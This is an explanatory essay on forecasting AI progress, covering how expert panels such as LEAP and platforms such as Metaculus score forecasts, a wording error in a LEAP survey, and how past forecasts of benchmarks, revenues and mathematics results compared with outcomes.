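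Four months was a long commitment for busy specialists, and about half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. Only five AI specialists answered the question on whether Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed, and the median of a group that small can move by years if one person leaves.

### LEAP's panel

LEAP participants do less work each time but receive a survey roughly every month for three years. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the institute recruited experts from lists of about 4,000 people, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes, and through recommendations from people already invited. Of these, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400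 members of the public, most of whom had actively participated in the institute's earlier studies.

People who agree to join such a panel may differ from those who don't. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement that pays particular attention to risks from AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. The results barely changed when the institute weighted the answers to correct for these differences, but weighting can't correct for traits the institute didn't measure, such as willingness to spend time thinking about AI.

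Not every panelist answers every survey. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the second one.

For most quantities, panellists give a median and their 25th and 75th percentiles, so disagreement between experts can be separated from each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that 51% of the total variation came from disagreement and 49% from individual uncertainty. A chart showing only the experts' medians would therefore leave out about half of the variation.

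Panellists also write down their reasons, which helps the institute find misunderstandings as well as arguments. It dropped one question, about AI in schools, because so many people had misread it. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Organisers need a score that encourages people to report what they really believe. An obvious candidate is the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened, so that somebody who said 70% gets 0.7 if the event occurs and 0.3 if it doesn't. But this rewards exaggeration. Two better rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score:

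Brier score = (p − o)²

Logarithmic score = ln(probability given to what happened)

Here p is the forecast probability of the event, and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is a penalty, so lower is better. The logarithmic score is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative for any other, so higher is better.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that a new model will beat a benchmark record this year. The table shows the score she would expect for each probability she might report.

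| Reported probability | Obvious score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 | −0.69 |
| **70%** | 0.58 | **0.210** | **−0.61** |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.250 | −0.76 |
| 99% | **0.70** | 0.294 | −1.39 |

Under the obvious rule she does best by claiming near certainty. Under the other two she does best by reporting 70%. Rules with this property are called proper. The reason is easy to see for the Brier score. If her true belief is q and she reports p, her expected penalty is

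q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

She cannot change the first term on the right. The second is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p equals q. Her expected logarithmic score is q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is also zero only when p equals q.

The two rules differ most when somebody is confident and wrong:

| Probability given to an event that did not happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
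|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| 90% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 97% | 0.94 | −3.51 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 99.999% | 0.99998 | −11.51 |

A discussion of *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?* raises the objection that the Brier score hardly separates 97% from 99.999%, although the second forecast implies a chance of being wrong that is 3,000 times smaller. For somebody deciding whether to prepare for AGI by 2030, forecasts of 3% and 0.001% are very different advice. If AGI arrives by then, the logarithmic score penalizes the 0.001% forecast much more heavily. The drawback of the logarithmic score is that one reckless forecast can outweigh years of good ones, whereas the Brier score limits the penalty for any single forecast to 1.

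### Metaculus points

Metaculus bases its points on the logarithmic score. Its Baseline score compares a forecast with a coin toss. For a yes-or-no question, the scale described in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* works out as

Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability given to what happened. A forecast of 50% always gets 0. A forecast of 80% gets +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. The site accepts nothing outside the range from 0.1% to 99.9%, so the worst possible result is −897 and the best is just under +100. Somebody who is wrong at 99.9% needs about nine nearly perfect answers to make up for it.

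The Peer score compares a member's forecast with everyone else's on the same question. It is 100 times the average difference between the member's logarithmic score and the others', so the Peer scores on a question add up to zero. A member earns few points for a correct forecast that everyone else also made.

On a date question, the score depends on how much probability the member placed around the actual date. Suppose one member spreads her forecast evenly over 50 years, which puts 2% on each year. Another puts half of his on a single five-year period, or 10% a year, and spreads the rest evenly over the other 45 years, at about 1.1% a year. If AGI arrives in his five-year period, his logarithmic score is higher than hers by ln(5), or about 1.6. If it arrives in any of the other 45 years, his score is lower by about 0.6.

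Metaculus averages scores over the whole time a question was due to stay open, even if it resolves early. Suppose a question about whether AI will arrive by a deadline was meant to run for ten years but resolves as "yes" after two. A member who said 80% throughout gets +68 for two years and 0 for the remaining eight, an average of about 14. The zeros discourage exaggerated early forecasts, though they look unfair to someone who was right. A question of this kind can only resolve early as "yes", so without the zeros members could gain by starting close to 100% and lowering their forecasts as the deadline approached, whatever they believed.

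A proper score encourages honest forecasts only if forecasters want the best average score. If only first place wins a prize, a forecaster who shares everyone else's estimate of 70% may do better to report 95%. She will probably beat the others if the event happens, and if it doesn't, finishing last is no worse for her than finishing second. Metaculus divides its tournament prizes among all forecasters with a positive total score, in proportion to the square of that score. It considers this essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions. Questions about AI are often not very independent, since one surprisingly good model can settle several of them in the same direction.

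### Why the median does well, and when it fails

Suppose five people predict the best score on a benchmark at the end of the year. They say 60, 65, 72, 85 and 88, and the result is 75. The median forecast, 72, is three points off, while the other four are off by at least ten. The forecasts that are too low and those that are too high cancel each other out.

On a single question, the median is the middle forecaster's answer, so that person scores as well as the median. But the middle forecaster changes from question to question. Over 100 questions, someone who is sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low will usually lose to the median, which is rarely far off. Outliers also affect the median less than they affect the average. If the highest forecaster had said 880 by mistake, the median would still be 72.

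The evidence from Metaculus favours large groups over simple ways of picking the best people from them. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* compared the community prediction with medians from small groups of its most accurate members, and the small groups rarely won. Metaculus also used to publish a forecast that weighted members by their records. On questions that resolved in 2021, it had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction. A commenter on the study pointed out that the comparison ignores cost, since the realistic choice may be between five excellent forecasters at $200 an hour and 200 unpaid strangers.

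Combining forecasts doesn't help if everyone makes the same mistake. If all five forecasters had overlooked a new training method and answered 20 points lower, at 40, 45, 52, 65 and 68, the median would be 23 points too low, and two of the five would be more accurate than the median. Adding another 500 people who had overlooked the same method would not improve it.

Even partly shared errors limit what a crowd can do. If each person's forecast is typically off by s years, and any two people's errors have a correlation of r, then the average of N forecasts is typically off by

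s × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ N)

With s = 10 years and r = 0.3, the average of ten people's forecasts has a typical error of 6.1 years. With a thousand people the error is 5.5 years, and adding more people can't bring it below about that level. The formula is for averages, but medians have the same problem.

Forecasters of AGI can easily share errors because they read the same few reports. In the XPT, one team wrote that it might be wise to defer to Ajeya Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the Metaculus community. Deferring to well-informed people is sensible for each individual. But if Metaculus members also look to Cotra, listing her forecast, the Metaculus median and the XPT median as three pieces of evidence partly counts her forecast three times.

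### When the result is decades away

Long contracts tie up money. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2050 if AGI exists by then, and a trader believes the chance is 50%. She can earn 4% a year by putting her money elsewhere. Over 24 years, a dollar would grow to about $2.56, so the contract is worth

$0.50 ÷ 2.56 ≈ $0.20

to her today. The opposite contract, which pays if AGI does not exist, is also worth 20 cents to her. She will therefore buy the first only if it costs less than 20 cents, and the second only if the first costs more than 80. At any price in between she has no reason to trade, so a price of 30 cents can survive even if every well-informed person thinks the chance is 50%.

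An exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on the money it holds. Traders can also sell early, but then their profit depends on what other people will think in a year or two, which may have little to do with whether AGI exists in 2050.

Payouts are also worth less in some futures than in others. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP panellists estimated the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Imagine a market on that question and a trader who believes the chance is 10%. She expects that a dollar after such a catastrophe would be worth only a fifth as much to her as a dollar now. A contract on the catastrophe is worth 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 cents to her, and one against it is worth 90 cents. She would gladly bet against the catastrophe at any price above

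2 ÷ (2 + 90) ≈ 2.2%

If every trader were like her, the market would show about 2% even though they all believed the probability was 10%. For human extinction, the price should be close to zero whatever people believed, since no winner could collect. The same problem affects contracts on AGI, but less severely. If people expect AGI to make everyone rich, an extra dollar in that future matters less to them, so they will pay too little for the contract.

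Points are also a weak incentive on long-range questions, because few people will work hard on a forecast for a score they may not live to see. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) concludes that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because feedback is slow and good short-term indicators of the long-run outcome are hard to find.

One substitute is to score people on nearer questions and give more weight to the distant forecasts of those who do well. LEAP mixes questions due within months with others due in 2030 or 2040, partly to find out whether accuracy on the near questions is related to beliefs about the distant ones. But according to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes around 100 separate questions to distinguish skilled forecasters from lucky ones. LEAP's first three surveys had 18 questions in total, many with answers years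 away. And someone can be excellent at predicting next year's benchmark scores without having any particular insight into how long AI will take to master the last few office jobs.

Another substitute is to let people decide how a question resolves, as LEAP's panel would for AGI. This helps with events that no test can define, but no one can score the forecasts until the event happens.

### Reciprocal scoring

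A third approach, reciprocal scoring, gives people a score within weeks because it doesn't need the true answer. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two separate groups and reward each person for getting close to the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if all the forecasters expect the others to aim for the truth, the natural answer for them to converge on is the most accurate one they can find.

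Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other could also settle on an answer that took little or no work. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick web search, or all say 500 million after serious work. In each case they all win the prize, and nobody can gain by changing only her own answer. But if one of them is known to do the serious work whatever happens, and the other two expect to reach the same answer by working equally hard, only the third outcome is stable. The method therefore depends on recruiting people who care about getting the answer right, and on everyone knowing that they care.

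In the main experiment by Karger and colleagues, 1,284 people recruited online made forecasts in early June 2021 about ten things that would be known on 30 June, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. The researchers randomly told some that the five most accurate would win $100, others that the prizes would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third group that a lottery would decide the winners. The median scores, where lower means smaller errors, were −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. Reciprocal scoring worked as well as rewarding accuracy directly, and both worked better than a lottery. When the researchers scored each person's whole range of percentiles, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than direct scoring (−0.51 against −0.61).

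This is good evidence that the method makes people try, but weaker evidence that it works for AGI. Superforecasters are known to be good at questions that resolve within a month, so trying to match them was a sensible way to get close to the truth, but nobody knows whether any group is good at forecasting AGI in 2050.

A second study used two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters. In August 2020, they estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median for deaths in 2020 without a change in policy was 280,000, but the actual number was almost 379,000. They expected about 110,000 deaths in 2021, but 317,000 had occurred by the end of September that year. Both teams' forecasts were much too low despite their close agreement, so agreement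 between groups can't replace checking forecasts against outcomes.

The usual objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards conformity. Somebody with an unusual but correct argument for AGI in 2029 will score poorly for predicting that year if the other group says 2045. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams should discover most arguments for themselves. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. This answer works for an obscure article that people will recognise as important once they see it, but less well for an argument that most people hear and reject. A forecaster who is confident that the argument is right, but expects the others to dismiss it, still has to leave it out of their forecast to get the best score.

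In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who replied said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average. Forecasters would probably be more tempted to do this on AGI, because published surveys and the Metaculus median give them an easy number to converge on. Organisers can limit the damage by also asking forecasters for their own beliefs without a reward, and publishing both sets of answers.

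### How 23% of a panel became a 23% chance

One of LEAP's first surveys described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid scenario, it can outcompete any human software engineer and do years of research in days or weeks. To be able to score the answers later, the institute asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists in 2030 would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%.

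Murphy and colleagues published the results in November 2025. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, and contrasted this with the much bolder predictions of AI companies' leaders. But the 23% was a share of votes, not a probability. For example, a candidate whom everyone expects to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

A reader named Yarrow Bouchard noticed the mistake, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out its consequences. The critic, who had earlier taken apart the *AI 2027* model, distinguished three questions that the institute had confused. Here is how one person might answer them:

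| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the chance that progress will be rapid? | 23% |
| What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice? | 36% |
| What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 30% |

The second answer allows for the panel being wrong. In titotal's example, she thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't:

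0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

For the third answer, suppose she expects 80% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 15% to choose it otherwise. The average, weighted by her probabilities, is 0.23 × 80 + 0.77 × 15 ≈ 30%. That is her best answer if the institute penalises the square of her error, which titotal says it does. If it penalised the absolute error instead, her best answer would be 15%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

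The survey asked the third question, but a footnote in the paper described the second, and the main text reported the results as answers to the first. Since the researchers mixed up the questions, the panellists could have too, especially as they had to read three and a half pages of scenarios with no reminder of the question at the end. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said he had misread the question. Nobody knows how many others did, so the 23% can't be converted into a probability.

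Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow one, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by 2030, while Metaculus's median forecast for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032. Panellists who expected less progress than in the slow scenario had no option that fitted their view, and starting from such an ambitious case may have made faster progress seem more plausible to everyone.

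The institute accepted the point about wording and corrected the paper, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director and a co-author of the paper, defended the original design. He argued that even if a stubborn panellist will say "rapid" whatever happens, it is still useful to ask that panellist to predict colleagues' answers, and researchers can reward accuracy. In titotal's view, a single answer can't separate a forecaster's expectations about AI progress from their expectations about the panel. Someone who answers 50% may think that rapid progress has an even chance and that the panel will be well informed, or may think that the panellists will choose at random.

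Karger also said the error had little effect on the paper's main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. That is fair, since the error affected one of 18 questions. But that question was one of the few about AI progress in general, and the one a journalist would be most likely to quote. To fix the problem, titotal suggested asking people directly for the chance of each scenario, then adding a separate question about the panel for the institute to score.

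In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists when a rapid-progress scenario would arrive. The earlier figure of 23% is no use for judging whether they changed their minds, because nobody can tell which question people answered in 2025.

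## How well platforms, tournaments and panels have forecast AI

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI in 2050, but the people who make such forecasts have also predicted benchmark scores, the results of a mathematics competition and company revenues. Many of those outcomes are now known, and most of the forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on several benchmarks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. On MATH, a set of competition-style maths problems, the actual score was in the "far right tail" of their distributions, meaning they had thought such a high score very unlikely. By the second year,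 machine learning researchers were giving more realistic probabilities, but superforecasters still expected too little progress.

### Four AI questions in the XPT

The XPT is a larger test. Its participants answered 172 questions and made their last changes on 31 October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four questions about AI's abilities:

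| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, surprised both groups most. How far apart the groups look on that question depends on the scoring rule:

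| | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.955 | (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.835 | 0.12 |
| Logarithmic score (higher is better) | ln 0.023 ≈ −3.77 | ln 0.086 ≈ −2.45 | 1.32 |

Both groups scored terribly under the Brier score, where a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25, and the difference between them is small. The logarithmic score separates them much more clearly because the difference in scores depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and the experts thought a gold medal almost four times as likely.

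The experts also gave higher probabilities to the other three outcomes. The four questions were far from independent, since better language models could raise performance on all of them at once. The evidence is therefore closer to one big surprise that the experts considered two to four times as likely as the superforecasters did. If the questions had been independent, multiplying the four ratios together would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

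### The same experts on climate technology

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experts lost their lead partly because they overestimated progress in climate technology more than the superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

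In both fields, specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did. They may simply have been optimistic about the technologies they worked on, and in AI the optimistic forecasts happened to be more accurate. Four related questions are too little evidence to tell whether the AI experts also understood something that the superforecasters had missed.

Neither kind of forecaster, working alone, beat the two very simple rules of predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the questions suited these rules, because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that the median beat the no-change rule, but the median didn't beat the trend rule. It therefore makes sense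 to extend the trend before paying for a panel, and then to ask the panel why the future should differ from it.

There is still some evidence of forecasting skill in the tournament results. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

The XPT's organisers had hoped to use accuracy on short-run questions to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. They found no significant relationship between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on any of the long-run risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. With only 38 resolved questions, luck has a large effect on each person's score, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected. For now, readers can't use the XPT's results to choose between its optimists and pessimists.

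More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts' logarithmic score will be better by ln(9), or about 2.2. If he doesn't, the superforecasters' score will be better by only about 0.08, so they would have to win about 26 questions like this to make up for losing one.

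### Metaculus and the charge of "near chance"

In 2023, Metaculus analysed its own record on AI, partly to answer a critic who had called its yes-or-no forecasts "near chance". The critic cited a Brier score of 0.237, little better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Metaculus replied that this figure came from a small subset of its questions. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the community prediction scored 0.207, compared with about 0.33 for guessing probabilities at random.

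Metaculus also checked 88 questions that asked for a number or a date, using the continuous ranked probability score. This score averages the Brier scores a forecast would get for every possible threshold (such as "Will the result be below 10?" and "Will the result be below 11?"). Lower scores are better. The table includes the record-weighted forecast that Metaculus then published.

| | Community prediction | Weighted by record | Simple baseline |
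|---|---|---|---|
| 64 yes-or-no questions | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| 88 questions about numbers or dates | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

A score of 0.207 is hard to interpret by itself. Someone whose probabilities are exactly right still can't avoid a penalty that averages p(1 − p). If every question had a true probability of 29%, that would be

0.29 × 0.71 ≈ 0.206

The community therefore did about as well as a perfectly calibrated forecaster would on questions whose true probabilities were all 29% or 71%. In a simulation, Metaculus found that even if its average forecasts had been exactly right, they would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The score is compatible with good judgement on hard questions, so calling it "near chance" was unfair. Still, the forecasts removed only a modest part of the uncertainty. On questions about all subjects that resolved in 2021, the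 community's score was about half as large.

The result for numbers and dates looks better, with an error 44% smaller than the baseline's, but that baseline simply spread its probability evenly over the whole range a question allowed. If a question about a benchmark allows anything from 0% to 100%, a member can beat the baseline just by knowing roughly what the best score is today. A trend line like the XPT's is much harder to beat, and Metaculus's analysis didn't include one. A member of Metaculus's staff explained in the discussion that the community had been overconfident on the number and date questions where it did badly. The weighted forecast was even more overconfident because Metaculus deliberately pushed it further towards the extremes.

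Most of the 152 questions also have little bearing on AGI timelines. The set covered laws, export bans, company funding and the popularity of research topics as well as AI's abilities. Metaculus acknowledged that a good record across all these subjects doesn't guarantee accuracy on any one of them. A question's score can also include forecasts from its final weeks, when the answer may be fairly obvious.

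Newer evidence is patchy because many AI questions get few forecasters. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported annualized revenues* (2024) asked for the total at the end of 2025. When seven people had answered, their median was $15.7 billion. According to You and Bye, in *An update on AI's most important number*, OpenAI's annualized revenue was $13 billion by August 2025 and Anthropic's reached $9 billion by December, so the total was at least $22 billion even without xAI. A later version of the page, Metaculus' *Total OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI annualized revenues 2025* (2024), had 13 forecasters and an estimate of $29.8 billion. An investor could have got a good estimate there late in the year, but would have planned for too small an industry by relying on the early one.

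### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers on the future of AI since 2016. It invites people who have published at leading AI conferences, most of whom are not forecasters. Its main question is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The respondent numbers below are from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates are from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey.

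| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

All three changes moved the date earlier. That is a bad sign, because a forecaster who expects to move her date earlier next year should move it now. The evidence is weak, though, because three random changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time, and the surveys had different respondents.

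For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses and got 2,052 responses (about 10%). It analyzed answers from 1,580 people after removing those it had invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, since these companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to build its list. As in earlier rounds, a different wording gave a very different answer. The median was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation.

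In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares the survey's mathematics forecasts with what happened. The median respondent expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that thousands of AI agents worked on it in parallel for 88 hours. AI Impacts published its survey the same month.

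A median of 2054 leaves some probability for earlier years. If one of the researchers had spread the first half of her probability evenly over the 30 years to 2054, she would have given about a 3% chance to a solution by September 2026, close to what the XPT's superforecasters had given the Olympiad medal. AI also had successes besides Navier–Stokes. In May an OpenAI model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and in July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

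The researchers' answers were also hard to reconcile. They expected machines to do every task better than people by 2042, but to need another 12 years to solve a famous maths problem. Both could be true, since a machine could be better than every living mathematician and still fail at problems that have defeated them all, but it would have to keep failing for over a decade. In the previous survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the researchers expected a solution in 27 years, or around 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Between the two surveys, the date for every task moved five years earlier, while the date for the maths problem moved about four years later. Many respondents had probably not compared the two dates.

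LEAP's experts came closer. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Helping is easier than solving, which may explain some of the difference. Todd, a panelist who was more optimistic than most about coding benchmarks, gave only a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027.

Metaculus' question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had 17 forecasters and a median forecast of December 2035. The AI has to work independently, and a peer-reviewed journal has to publish the proof. The question could remain open long after the mathematics is settled, because reviewing a long proof can take years and the AI's independence may be disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, accused OpenAI of copying an approach he had developed with a colleague at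 Anthropic, which OpenAI denied.

### LEAP's forecasts so far

LEAP began in 2025, and AI progress passed some of its forecasts within weeks or months. Where a forecast comes from a single group, the table gives that group's median.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% (experts) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
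| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | About $105 billion by the end of July |
| Share of work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |

LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a benchmark of very difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert surveyed expected the top score to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score almost immediately.

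The miss is less dramatic given how few problems were involved. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the relevant set had only 15, so a score of 33% means five solved. When the survey opened, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 added two that no model had solved before. Because the set is so small, the 95% confidence interval for its score is wide, running from about 15% to 58%. The benchmark's problems also change over time, and the forecast was about the best result on any version. Repeated attempts by companies make a lucky high score more likely, and forecasters should have allowed for that. But luck probably can't explain the whole miss, because Todd reports a score of 53% by the end of 2025.

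The time-horizon forecasts show a different problem. In spring 2026, the experts' median for the end of the year implied that the record would double about every seven months. Their median of 2030 for a horizon of eight hours implied a much slower pace after that:

log₂(8 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 1.2 doublings between the end of 2026 and 2030

If the date is mid-2030, each doubling would take about 34 months. The experts therefore expected the old trend to continue for the rest of the year, and doublings to take nearly five times as long after that. The two medians may come from different people, but such a sharp slowdown is hard to explain. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, METR's May figure of 3.1 hours would grow to eight hours in early 2027.

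Superforecasters gave 2028, two years before the experts. Their answers still implied a slowdown, to about 15 months per doubling, but a much milder one than the experts' answers did. This reversed the usual order. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey a few months earlier, experts tended to predict more progress when the two groups disagreed. The superforecasters may have learned from their earlier misses, as Steinhardt's researchers apparently did. They had also revised their view of AI's long-term impact by more than the experts had. A client who still discounts superforecasters' AI forecasts as too slow may be correcting for a bias that superforecasters no longer have.

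Early lists of LEAP's failed forecasts contain too many underestimates, because a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong before its deadline. If a panellist predicts a 14% score by the end of 2026 and AI reaches 33% the previous winter, the error is clear immediately, but a forecast of 60% can't be shown to be too high until the deadline. This can't explain the XPT's results on benchmarks, because the organisers compared those forecasts with scores for dates that had already passed. But it is a good reason to wait for LEAP's 2026 deadlines before measuring the panel's bias.

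### Why so many forecasts were too low

Todd's explanation of his errors is useful because he made formal forecasts on LEAP and later reviewed them. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is a sensible compromise if both trends are equally likely, but whichever one continues, the forecasts will all be wrong in the same direction. One misjudgement of the overall pace can therefore produce ten bad forecasts, which shouldn't be counted as ten separate signs of poor judgement.

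His other mistake was to treat a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, like one from 10% to 12%. Because the score doubled, the rise is closer to one from 10% to 20%. Scores on many benchmarks follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the 100% limit. A common way to extrapolate such a curve is to multiply the odds of a correct answer, p ÷ (1 − p), by the same factor each year.

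Suppose the best score rises from 5% to 20% in a year. The odds rise from 1:19 to 1:4, a factor of 4.75. The table compares a forecast that repeats this factor with one that adds another 15 points each year:

| | Adding 15 points a year | Multiplying the odds by 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% |
| After 1 year | 20% | 20% |
| After 2 years | 35% | 54% |
| After 3 years | 50% | 85% |

Both forecasters saw the same two scores, but their forecasts for two years later are 35 points apart. Following the curve can also make a forecast too high if some of a benchmark's problems are faulty or the last few are unusually hard. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasters expected a top score of 88% in 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, but the best model got 81%. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes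 at the end of 2025.

The median expert in LEAP's first three surveys also spent only about seven minutes on each question. That is enough time to look up a benchmark's current score, but hardly enough to fit a curve to past scores or read how the benchmark works. Todd calls his own forecasts for the panel rushed. More time alone may not help much, since superforecasters spent about twice as long and usually predicted less progress than experts.

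Superforecasters' general habits probably contributed too. They learned mostly on geopolitical questions, where the safest first guess is usually that next year will look like this year. This no-change rule did well on most of the XPT's questions, but it was a very bad starting point for AI benchmarks. Forecasters who moved only partway from it towards the truth still ended up far too low.

### Where caution was right

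AI's effects on the wider economy have been much slower to appear. Most forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. Todd agreed, and he notes that none has happened. The most optimistic forecasts can also fail. Todd predicted that the leading AI companies would have a combined yearly revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026, but by October he thought this might be too high.

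Cautious forecasts were also accurate over short periods. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked Metaculus members how likely a solution was before July 2025. The 73 people who answered gave a median chance of 1%, and no solution came by the deadline. OpenAI's solution came 14 months later, so a good score on this question was almost no evidence that a member could predict what came next.

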